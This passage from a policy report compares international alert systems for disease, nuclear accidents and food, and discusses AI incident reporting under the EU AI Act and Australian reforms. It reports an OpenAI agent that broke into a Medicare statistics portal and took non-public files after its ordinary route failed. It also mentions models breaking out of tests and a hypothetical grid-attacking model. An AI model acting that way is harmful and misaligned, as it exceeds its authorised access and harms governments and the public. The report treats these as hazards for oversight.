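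If the AI Office took the alert seriously, the Commission could act quickly. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission impose urgent interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order to keep a model off the market, based only on an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. But this model, like OpenAI's agents in July, is dangerous because of what it might do inside the company, and an order not to sell it would leave it running there. A binding promise to cut off the model's internet access would help more.

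### Is a majority vote too high a bar?

The regulation's recitals justify the majority vote by citing the consequences an alert could have for a developer. An alert might lead to an intrusive evaluation and months of legal work, and a small group of members could be wrong, hold a grudge, or have an interest in a rival company. An alert backed by 31 independent experts is also harder to dismiss as one expert's personal preoccupation.

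The AI Office also has a good reason to want discretion. Christoph describes it as badly understaffed, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030. If every alert triggered an evaluation, the panel would in effect decide how the office spent its time, without having to weigh one case against another.

The Commission's first draft required a qualified majority to issue an alert. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) objected that this bar was unnecessarily high, because an alert does not automatically lead to action. The Commission lowered the requirement to a simple majority in the final version, but the same objection applies because the AI Office already filters out false alarms when it decides whether to act, so a demanding vote beforehand mostly adds delay.

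If the AI Office responds to an alert with a confidential request for information, a mistaken alert takes up some of the developer's staff time, whereas a missed danger could do far more harm. This favours letting fewer members send an urgent alert, perhaps 20, the number who can already ask for a developer's documents. The case for this would be weaker if alerts became public at once, because a mistaken one could then damage a company's reputation and share price.

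Too much secrecy, however, makes an alert easy to ignore. The Future of Life Institute wanted the panel to publish its alerts without identifying the model or the developer, and the AI Office to publish a summary of each decision. Readers might still guess the developer, so publication could wait until the problem had been fixed. In the meantime, the AI Office could tell the panel and the AI Board why it closed an alert. That would take little work, and governments would at least learn that the experts had been worried.

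## How international alert systems work in health, nuclear power and food

A qualified alert goes to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to pass it on. Three older systems carry warnings between governments. The International Health Regulations cover disease, a 1986 convention covers nuclear accidents, and the EU's Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed covers unsafe food and animal feed, such as contaminated eggs.

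### When a country must report an outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, runs the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. An earlier version required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China did not have to report SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. SARS had been spreading in southern China for about three months before WHO heard from the government in February 2003. Governments rewrote the rules in 2005 to cover any event that can spread disease across borders.

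WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current text, including changes that governments adopted in 2024. Under its Annex 2, a country must always report a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or human flu of a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
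2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. Officials must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera and Ebola. The 2024 amendments added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause to this list, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

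The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts when the assessment ends, and national authorities are supposed to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. A report can therefore take three days to reach WHO from a health ministry without anyone missing a deadline, and longer if a district office was slow to send it to the ministry.

The fourth question is about how other countries might react, not the disease. It covers outbreaks that could hurt a country's tourism or exports, the ones a government has most reason to keep quiet about.

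### Ebola in Ituri, May 2026

On 5 May 2026, according to an outbreak notice from WHO (2026), the agency received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers had died there within four days. Ten days later, laboratories confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO has not published a scoring of the outbreak against Annex 2, but a reasonable one would be:

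| Question | On 5 May | On 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes: health workers were dying | Yes: 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes: nobody knew the cause | Yes: the last outbreak of this virus was in 2012 |
| Risk of international spread? | Probably: many people pass through the area | Yes: Uganda had confirmed a case in its capital |
| Risk of restrictions? | Unclear | Yes: earlier Ebola outbreaks had led to them |

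The two clear answers on 5 May were enough to require notification, so officials did not need to know that the disease was Ebola. If the national authorities had the report that day, their notification was due by 8 May at the latest. In its notice, which has figures up to 16 May, WHO said its staff were still following up with Congo and Uganda on the official notification. This probably did little harm, because WHO already knew about the outbreak and had people working on it.

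Time was also lost before the alert and in the laboratory. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, three weeks before confirmation. The provincial laboratory tested the first 20 samples for Ebola with its standard equipment, and all were negative. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) warns that this equipment cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. Staff still sent samples to the national laboratory, which found the virus.

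### Acting on rumours

WHO can also use unofficial reports, such as a news story or a doctor's email, but it must ask the government concerned to verify them before acting. The government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. A country that finds an imported case must also tell WHO within 24 hours, so a neighbour's laboratory can reveal an outbreak that the country of origin has missed or hidden.

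Under the International Health Regulations, if a government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries. Before the 2024 amendments, the wording was "may". But WHO cannot send investigators without the government's consent, and the regulations include no fine for failing to report.

WHO normally does not share a country's notification with other governments until certain conditions are met, such as an emergency declaration or confirmed international spread. This makes it easier for a government to report early, but it leaves neighbouring countries uninformed for a while.

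COVID-19 tested the verification procedure. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a statement by the health authority in Wuhan, China, about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, about a day late. The procedure worked in that WHO found out without waiting for China to notify it. But WHO could only ask questions, and China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

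### How WHO declares an emergency

The formal alert is the declaration of a *public health emergency of international concern*, an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after consulting the country where the outbreak is. If the two can't agree within 48 hours, a committee of outside experts gives its view first, but the Director-General doesn't have to follow it. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members had advised against it.

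A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

| Outbreak | WHO learned of it | Declaration | Days | Cases at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | More than 1,700 confirmed, probable or suspected |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Nearly 8,000 confirmed |
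| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |

In June 2014, seven weeks before the first of these declarations, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said that the West African Ebola epidemic was out of control. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. A WHO-appointed panel led by Barbara Stocking reported in 2015 that there had been "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. It also suggested an intermediate level of alert, because having to choose between a full emergency and no alert encouraged officials to wait.

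The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, split over whether to advise declaring an emergency, and met again a week later. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared an emergency at the first meeting. It was at least as critical of how governments responded. Most waited through February to see what would happen, and many took strong measures only after 11 March, when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, a term with no legal meaning in the regulations. The emergency declaration, which was the formal alert under the regulations, had by then been in force for six weeks.

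The 2024 amendments therefore created a higher level, the *pandemic emergency*. It applies to an infectious disease that meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and fair international action involving whole governments and societies.

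The higher level gives WHO hardly any extra power, since both levels lead to the same non-binding recommendations. It mainly serves to signal to governments that the situation is worse. It came into force for most countries in September 2025, but the United States and a few others rejected the amendments, according to the South Centre (2025), a research body for developing countries.

Tedros first had to consider the new level in May 2026, and decided that the Ebola outbreak did not reach it. He declared the ordinary emergency before a committee had met, which he told reporters no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him. If WHO had worked this way in January 2020, the split committee would not have delayed the declaration.

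The early declaration did not stop the epidemic in Congo. By 24 November there had been more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). In August the committee wrote in WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) that basic measures such as finding cases and following up their contacts had not consistently reached enough people. It blamed armed conflict, lack of trust in the authorities and weak coordination, among other things. Uganda received the same warning and had no new cases between 16 July and the August meeting, but it had far fewer cases to begin with and no war in the affected area. The contrast is therefore better evidence of how conditions affect the response to an alert than of how well the alert itself worked.

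### What reporting can cost a country

On the day of the declaration, WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. The next day the United States announced restrictions on visitors from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). South Sudan was included even though, four days later, WHO still listed only Congo and Uganda as having detected the virus. Canada and the United Arab Emirates also imposed entry bans. The EU did not, even after the United States urged European countries to do so before the football World Cup, as Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reported.

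A senior Ugandan health official, Diana Atwine, complained that blanket travel restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly", according to The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). WHO's chief, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made much the same argument in The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). But Uganda had itself closed its border with Congo in late May, against WHO's advice (PBS, *Uganda closes its border with Congo*).

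The regulations allow a country to go beyond WHO's advice if its measures are no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives. If the measures significantly disrupt international traffic, the country must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain why it took them. WHO can ask the country to reconsider, but can't force it to. The Stocking panel found that in 2014 nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. In November 2021, when South African scientists announced the omicron variant of COVID-19, Britain banned flights from the region within about a day, and the United States and the EU soon imposed restrictions too.

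WHO called such measures baseless in its declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), but that is too strong as a general claim. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that travel restrictions cut the number of COVID-19 cases exported from China by nearly 80% until mid-February. A government that wants a few weeks to prepare may be right to impose them. The country that reported the outbreak still bears much of the cost while its neighbours benefit, and the regulations provide no compensation. The 2024 amendments set up a financing arrangement, but it is for building up health systems, not replacing lost trade.

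It is hard to say how often this leads governments to hide outbreaks, because outbreaks that stay hidden are not recorded. Uganda kept reporting its cases in 2026 despite the bans.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Other countries learned of it on 28 April, when contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials ruled out a leak of their own and asked the Soviet government, which announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. By then the radioactive cloud had crossed several countries whose governments could not advise people in time to stay indoors or keep cows off the grass.

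Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted a treaty on notification. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another country. The government responsible must then "forthwith" notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA, which passes the news on to all its members.

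The government must also promptly send whatever it has on:

- the time, place and type of accident, and the facility involved
- the cause and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount and make-up of the release, and its height
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- radiation measurements, and any protective steps outside the site

This list is well designed because it contains what a neighbouring country would need to predict where the radioactive material will land. Each country must also keep a contact point available at all times. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the convention, including four international organisations.

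The convention covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and transport, but not nuclear weapons, for which notification is optional. It sets no deadline in hours and gives the IAEA no power to demand an answer or inspect a site. The government that had the accident decides whether the release could matter abroad. Governments may take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any country can opt out of this when it joins.

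In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in amounts too small to harm anyone there. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019, from more than 1,300 measurements, that the material had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. Even if the material did come from Mayak, Russia could have argued that harmless traces abroad did not trigger the duty to notify. Radiation detectors partly serve the same purpose as verification in health, because a government can't keep a radioactive cloud inside its borders. They can show that a release happened and roughly where, but not what caused it.

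### The INES scale and Fukushima

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event is, much as the Richter scale did for earthquakes.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | |
| 2 | Incident | |
| 3 | Serious incident | |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
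| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

Each step on the scale represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Ratings are based on the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers at the site, and how many layers of protection failed, so a near miss can be rated even if no radiation escaped. Participation is voluntary, and the country where the event happened decides the rating. No level on the scale triggers the convention's duty to notify, which depends on whether a release could matter in another country. A government may therefore have to notify its neighbours before anyone has worked out a rating.

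The Fukushima accident in Japan shows why alerts should stay separate from severity ratings. An earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's power on 11 March 2011, and Japan was in contact with the IAEA that same day. Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of 4 on 12 March, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April, a month after the accident began.

Over that month the rating lagged far behind events. By the evening of 12 March, when the accident was still rated as having only local consequences, the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Most of the radioactive material escaped in March. The final change came from new estimates of how much had already escaped, but many people took it to mean that the plant had suddenly got much worse. Because INES stops at 7, the change also put Fukushima on the same level as Chernobyl, although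 the regulator estimated its release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's.

Officials cannot rate an accident by the size of its release until someone has measured the release. If the evacuation had depended on reaching level 5, it would have started six days later. This delay matters less for a scale meant only for public communication, although Japan's revisions probably damaged trust in its officials.

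After Fukushima, IAEA members asked the agency to provide its own analysis of how an emergency might develop, as well as relaying what the affected country tells it. This goes further than the 1986 convention, but the agency still depends on that country for most of its data.

### The EU's food alerts

The Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) has operated since 1979 and handles far more warnings than the health and nuclear systems. It connects the food safety authorities of the EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein with the European Commission and the EU's food safety agency.

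A case might start with an inspection, a consumer complaint, a laboratory test or a report from a company. EU law requires a food business to withdraw food it has reason to believe is unsafe, and to tell the authorities. The national authority then chooses a class of notification.

| Class | When an authority uses it |
|---|---|
| Alert | Another member needs, or might need, to act quickly |
| Information for follow-up | Another member may need to act, but not quickly |
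| Information for attention | The product is only in the notifying country, or is not or no longer on sale |
| Border rejection | A border post turned away a shipment because of a health risk |
| News | The information is unconfirmed or from an informal source |

Suppose a Dutch laboratory finds salmonella in chicken that a wholesaler has sent to Belgium and Germany. The Dutch authority has 48 hours from learning of the risk to send an alert to the European Commission, which has 24 hours to pass it on to every member of the alert system. The Commission checks that the alert is complete and belongs in the system, but doesn't test the chicken. The Belgian and German authorities trace the shipments and make sure that shops withdraw the meat. They must immediately tell the Commission what they have done. If national measures are not enough, the Commission can restrict or ban the product across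 the EU.

Members sent about 5,400 notifications in 2024, or roughly 15 a day, up from about 4,700 in 2023. The growth could reflect more testing as well as more contaminated food. Only some notifications are alerts. In 2020, about 1,400 of some 3,900 were.

The system still depends on a national authority deciding to use it. In early June 2017 Belgium's food agency learned that eggs contained fipronil, an insecticide that farmers may not use on animals raised for food. It notified RASFF about seven weeks later, on 20 July, and said it had delayed because of a criminal investigation. Shops in several countries then withdrew millions of eggs. The amounts of fipronil were mostly too small to make anyone ill, but nobody could be sure of that in June.

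Fast warnings can also be wrong. During a deadly E. coli outbreak in May 2011, officials in Hamburg named Spanish cucumbers as a source. Within days, further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain, and in June investigators traced the outbreak to sprouted seeds. By then Spanish growers had lost much of their market, and they estimated their losses at around €200 million a week. Waiting for certainty while people were dying would have been hard to justify. The EU later paid more than €200 million to vegetable growers in the affected countries, so they did not bear the whole cost of the mistake. Health and nuclear alert systems have no comparable compensation.

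### The three systems compared

| | Health | Nuclear | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One case of four named diseases, or two yeses to four questions | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | A health risk from food or feed |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" | 48 hours for an alert, then 24 for the Commission to relay it |
| Verification | WHO asks, and the government must answer within 24 hours | None in the convention | The Commission checks the notice; national authorities test the food |
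| Publicity | Notifications start out confidential; emergency declarations are public | The IAEA tells governments; details are free to use unless the sender asks for confidence | A public database, normally without company names |
| Binding force | Countries must notify, but may ignore WHO's advice | Countries must notify, but nobody has to respond | Members must notify, act under EU food law and report back |

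Of the three systems, only the EU's food alert system reliably obliges anyone to act on a warning. EU countries share a market, a body of food law and a court that can enforce it, whereas WHO and the IAEA deal with governments that have accepted a duty to inform and very little else. A worldwide system with the EU's powers would be much harder to negotiate. The United States has rejected even fairly mild amendments to the International Health Regulations.

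Food notifications are also routine. Several countries may send one on the same day, and each notice concerns a particular product, such as a batch of chicken, rather than the whole country. WHO declared only eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024, so each one made headlines and identified particular countries as dangerous. A lower threshold catches problems earlier, and by making reports common, it can also make each one less damaging to send. That would matter for AI developers as well as for governments.

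## One incident, several governments

When a danger reaches several countries at once, their regulators have to settle who assesses it and whether the others must accept the result. Under *separate duties*, the company reports to every regulator with power over it, as AI developers do now, and each regulator makes its own assessment. Under a *lead authority*, one body assesses the danger for a group of countries under rules they have agreed, as the European Medicines Agency does in the EU. Under *reliance*, a regulator accepts another's assessment because it trusts the work or lacks the staff to repeat it, but can stop doing so at any time.

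### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators relied heavily on one another until March 2019. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and other authorities largely accepted the FAA's work. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

In an emergency airworthiness directive, the FAA told pilots how to counter the fault, and airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on new software. In December, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A congressional committee made that estimate public a year later.

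On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Authorities then grounded the aircraft in this order:

| Date | Authority | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia | Two nearly new aircraft of one type had crashed soon after take-off within five months |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the UK, the EU and others | The same |
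| 13 March | Canada | Satellite tracking that suggested the two flights had behaved alike |
| 13 March | United States | Refined satellite data, and wreckage that showed how the aircraft was set up |

On 11 March the FAA told other authorities that the MAX was airworthy. The next day its acting head said a review had found no basis for grounding it. The authorities that grounded it first had no better data than the FAA, and probably much less, but they applied a different burden of proof. EASA grounded the MAX because it could not rule out a common cause for the two crashes, while the FAA wanted evidence of one before acting.

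The FAA had the most information about the MAX but was the last major authority to ground it. Waiting for data is a defensible rule, and American airlines had flown the aircraft thousands of times without a crash. But the FAA was also judging its own work, since it had approved the design and let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Nobody can say how much that affected its decision.

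No 737 MAX crashed in the two days between the Chinese and American grounding orders. The harmful delay was the four months between the first crash and the second, when other authorities relied on the FAA's directive and the FAA had not published its estimate of 15 more crashes. A regulator that relies on another's conclusion also needs to see the analysis behind it.

After that, several authorities insisted on checking Boeing's changes themselves, and EASA said it would not delegate the job to the FAA. They let the MAX fly again on very different dates:

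| Authority | Cleared the MAX to fly |
|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 |
| Canada | 20 January 2021 |
| EU | 27 January 2021 |
| Australia | 26 February 2021 |
| India | August 2021 |
| China | December 2021, with passenger flights from January 2023 |

Some of the extra time allowed for real scrutiny. Canada and the EU, for example, let pilots silence a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency, which the FAA did not. It is less clear what China's extra year achieved, and its trade dispute with the United States makes its motives hard to judge.

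Only a few authorities have enough engineers to withdraw their reliance in this way. Even fewer regulators are capable of assessing frontier AI. No American authority certifies models, so other governments have no official assessment to rely on, and in practice they rely on the developer.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021 the EU had a lead authority for vaccine safety, but national governments could still act on their own. Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's covid vaccine on 7 March, after a vaccinated woman died with blood clots. Denmark suspended the vaccine altogether on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. The European Medicines Agency advised throughout that vaccination could continue while it investigated.

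At this stage the disagreement was about evidence. Germany had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. EMA's safety committee, PRAC, reported on 18 March that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots and that its benefits outweighed its risks. But PRAC found that people under 50 had suffered 12 of these brain clots, against an expected 1.35. EMA disagreed with the suspension, but the German signal was real. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination the next day.

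On 7 April PRAC concluded that unusual clots with low blood platelets were a very rare side effect of the vaccine. After that, European governments mostly accepted the same evidence, but their policies diverged further.

| Country | Policy in April 2021 |
|---|---|
| UK | Under-30s offered another vaccine where possible |
| France | Only for people aged 55 and over |
| Germany, Italy | Mainly for people aged 60 and over |
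| Sweden, Finland | Only for people aged 65 and over |
| Denmark | Withdrawn from the vaccination programme |

Estimates from the Winton Centre at Cambridge University, which studied how to communicate risk, explain much of the spread. They compare the benefits and harms of vaccinating 100,000 people, with the benefits counted over 16 weeks:

| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented, few infections | The same, many infections | Serious clots caused |
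|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

For people in their twenties, the vaccine causes more clots than it prevents intensive-care admissions when infections are low. When infections are high, it prevents about six admissions for every clot it causes. Denmark had its epidemic under control, had vaccinated most of its elderly people and had other vaccines. Its health authority said it broadly agreed with the EMA and would have kept using the vaccine in a worse epidemic.

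France and Germany had similar epidemics but chose different age limits, so local conditions don't explain every difference. The two governments probably judged uncertain evidence differently. Their visible disagreement may also have reduced confidence in the vaccine. In a YouGov poll later that March, 55% of Germans and 61% of French people called the vaccine unsafe, though news of the clots would have worried people even if every government had acted together.

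More data can settle whether a vaccine causes clots, but Denmark and a country with full hospitals will still, rightly, choose different policies. An international warning therefore works better if it separates the finding from the advice. EMA did roughly this in late April, when it published the vaccine's benefits and risks by age and infection rate and left the age limits to national governments.

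The finding should apply across borders even more readily for AI. If one model runs in 50 countries, evidence that it breaks out of tests is relevant in all of them, although its instructions and tools may differ. But a country whose hospitals depend on the model, or whose government runs many old websites, is more exposed than a country with neither.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

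A 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents illustrated both kinds of information. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and took public and non-public files. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the portal held non-sensitive information such as spending figures, and that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information.

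The government did not hear about the incident for 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | At most 54 |
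| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 19 September | 9 |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only one of these gaps. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied to OpenAI and the clock had started on 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the email. The longest gap came earlier, because OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A deadline for reporting known incidents doesn't shorten the time a company takes to discover them.

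The nine-day delay inside the Australian government was a separate failure. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for public tip-offs about security flaws, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They then spent several days confirming that the portal had a flaw, which was sensible but addressed only the local problem. The email also disclosed that a company's AI model had hacked a government server, which mattered well beyond one portal, yet Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that weren't told for nine days. The 1986 nuclear convention avoids some of this trouble by requiring each country to keep a contact point available at all times.

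### What Australia decided

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the affair. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting thresholds and pathways, and mentioned Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. It also found that the government's procedures for malicious hacking, though well tested, were not designed to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Because staff were unsure how new the incident was, nobody considered its wider implications early on.

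The review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as hacking by agents. A model that deceived its developer could therefore have to be reported even if it hadn't broken into anything. The fourth recommendation is to explore ways to support timely reporting, including of near misses. One option, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to copy Australia's "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident.

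The eighth recommendation, however, is for officials to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The threat of prosecution could make developers less candid, so the scope of the limited-use protections will matter a great deal.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and went further than "consider" by committing to mandatory safeguards. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that frontier AI companies operating in Australia will have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security controls. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the reporting threshold and deadline are still undecided. Albanese gave no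 direct answer when asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarised.

### Can one government pass a report to another?

Australia's law will add another recipient of incident reports, but a government might also learn of an incident from a regulator elsewhere. If OpenAI had told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach in August, the office would have held confidential information about an American company and a weakness in an Australian server.

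Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The arrangement has to exist first, which is a problem if officials only start negotiating one during an emergency. Even with one in place, the AI Office doesn't have to share the report. Article 78 also preserves any rights and duties that authorities already have to issue warnings. That might let the office send Canberra a warning without the confidential details, though the article creates no new duty to do so.

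Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to use this route. They point out that most of the cost of a report comes from producing it, so sharing it adds a lot of value at little extra cost. They also suggest that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, could help American officials interpret what they receive.

Such arrangements can become routine, as they have in drug regulation. EMA and the FDA have had one since 2003, and their staff hold regular calls about drug safety in which they can discuss a possible problem before either agency has reached a conclusion. An AI version would need a suitable American partner, which is hard to find while the mandatory reports go to the states.

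California's law lists the American officials who may receive incident reports. It does not mention foreign governments, and it is unclear whether that omission forbids sharing reports with them. The US Constitution also bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, although states often sign non-binding memoranda.

State limits on sharing companies' internal-use assessments are even tighter, and Arnold and Llerena criticise them. An early warning about an unreleased model could therefore reach an office in Illinois and go no further. It would be least likely to reach a country like Australia, whose websites the model might attack.

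A developer can avoid most of these obstacles by consenting to have its report shared. The reporting form could include a box authorising the recipient to share the report with named regulators. Companies that want to send fewer reports would have some reason to tick it.

### The cost of duplicate reports

Suppose that in February 2027 a frontier model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, shuts down power grids in Europe and America, and seriously injures 60 people. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within two days. It would also have to tell New York and two offices in Illinois within 72 hours, and California within 15 days, or sooner if lives were still at risk. These reporting periods would start from different moments.

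Writing five short reports is a modest burden for a company with thousands of staff, but the company must also analyze each law separately in the middle of an emergency. An analyst who receives reports from the second and fifteenth days could mistake them for two incidents, because the company may have learned more and changed its account of the cause. Drug regulators reduce this risk by having companies keep the same case number in every follow-up, and AI regulators could do the same across borders.

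Some duplication is useful, however. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to a second authority, the warning would not have depended on one agency noticing it.

A common form would reduce the work of reporting an incident to several recipients. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set one out for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its news-based incident monitor, its portal for product recalls and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, then added others that supplied essential details. The form has 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses it.

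The OECD's definitions are broad. An incident includes harm to health, property, communities or the environment, among other things, and the harm does not have to be serious, as it does under the AI Act. The form also covers hazards, so it can be used to report events that most current laws leave out. The Medicare breach would qualify at least as a hazard.

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format before they build their reporting schemes, because aligning them afterwards would be costly. The EU and three American states have already written their rules, but Australia has not, so it could adopt the criteria from the start.

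The form has limits for frontier models. Anyone should be able to fill it in, including a victim or a journalist, so it can't demand much that only a developer would know. Perset and colleagues accept that regulators may want to give people with privileged access additional guidelines on causes and mitigations. After the Hugging Face breach, other governments most needed details about causes and mitigations.

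Countries are also free to ignore the framework. It complements national rules without replacing them, so two governments could adopt identical forms and still disagree about which events to report and how fast. It offers no guidance on preventive or corrective action. Even if a developer completed all 29 fields, the framework would not require the office that received the report to assess it, warn another country or take any other action.

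## Design choices for an international AI alert system

The OECD's common form would let governments describe an AI incident in the same terms, but no international body is responsible for using those descriptions to warn the countries at risk. Several governments proposed parts of such a system in the second half of 2026. Whoever builds one will have to decide who may raise an alert, what triggers it, how many levels there are, who checks the facts, who receives the warning, what recipients must do, and how to avoid punishing those who report.

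### What exists and what is only proposed

| Channel | Status in December 2026 | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Running among six developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Running since November 2024 | Test results and technical advice |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Running | Published assessments of the evidence |
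| US–China incident channel | Announced in September 2026 | Urgent warnings between two governments |
| Paris Declaration | Agreed in November 2026 | Warnings about serious incidents, if signatories keep their word |
| Singapore's reporting pilot | Proposed in October 2026 | Reports of incidents and near misses |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Proposed | Results of tests before a model's release |
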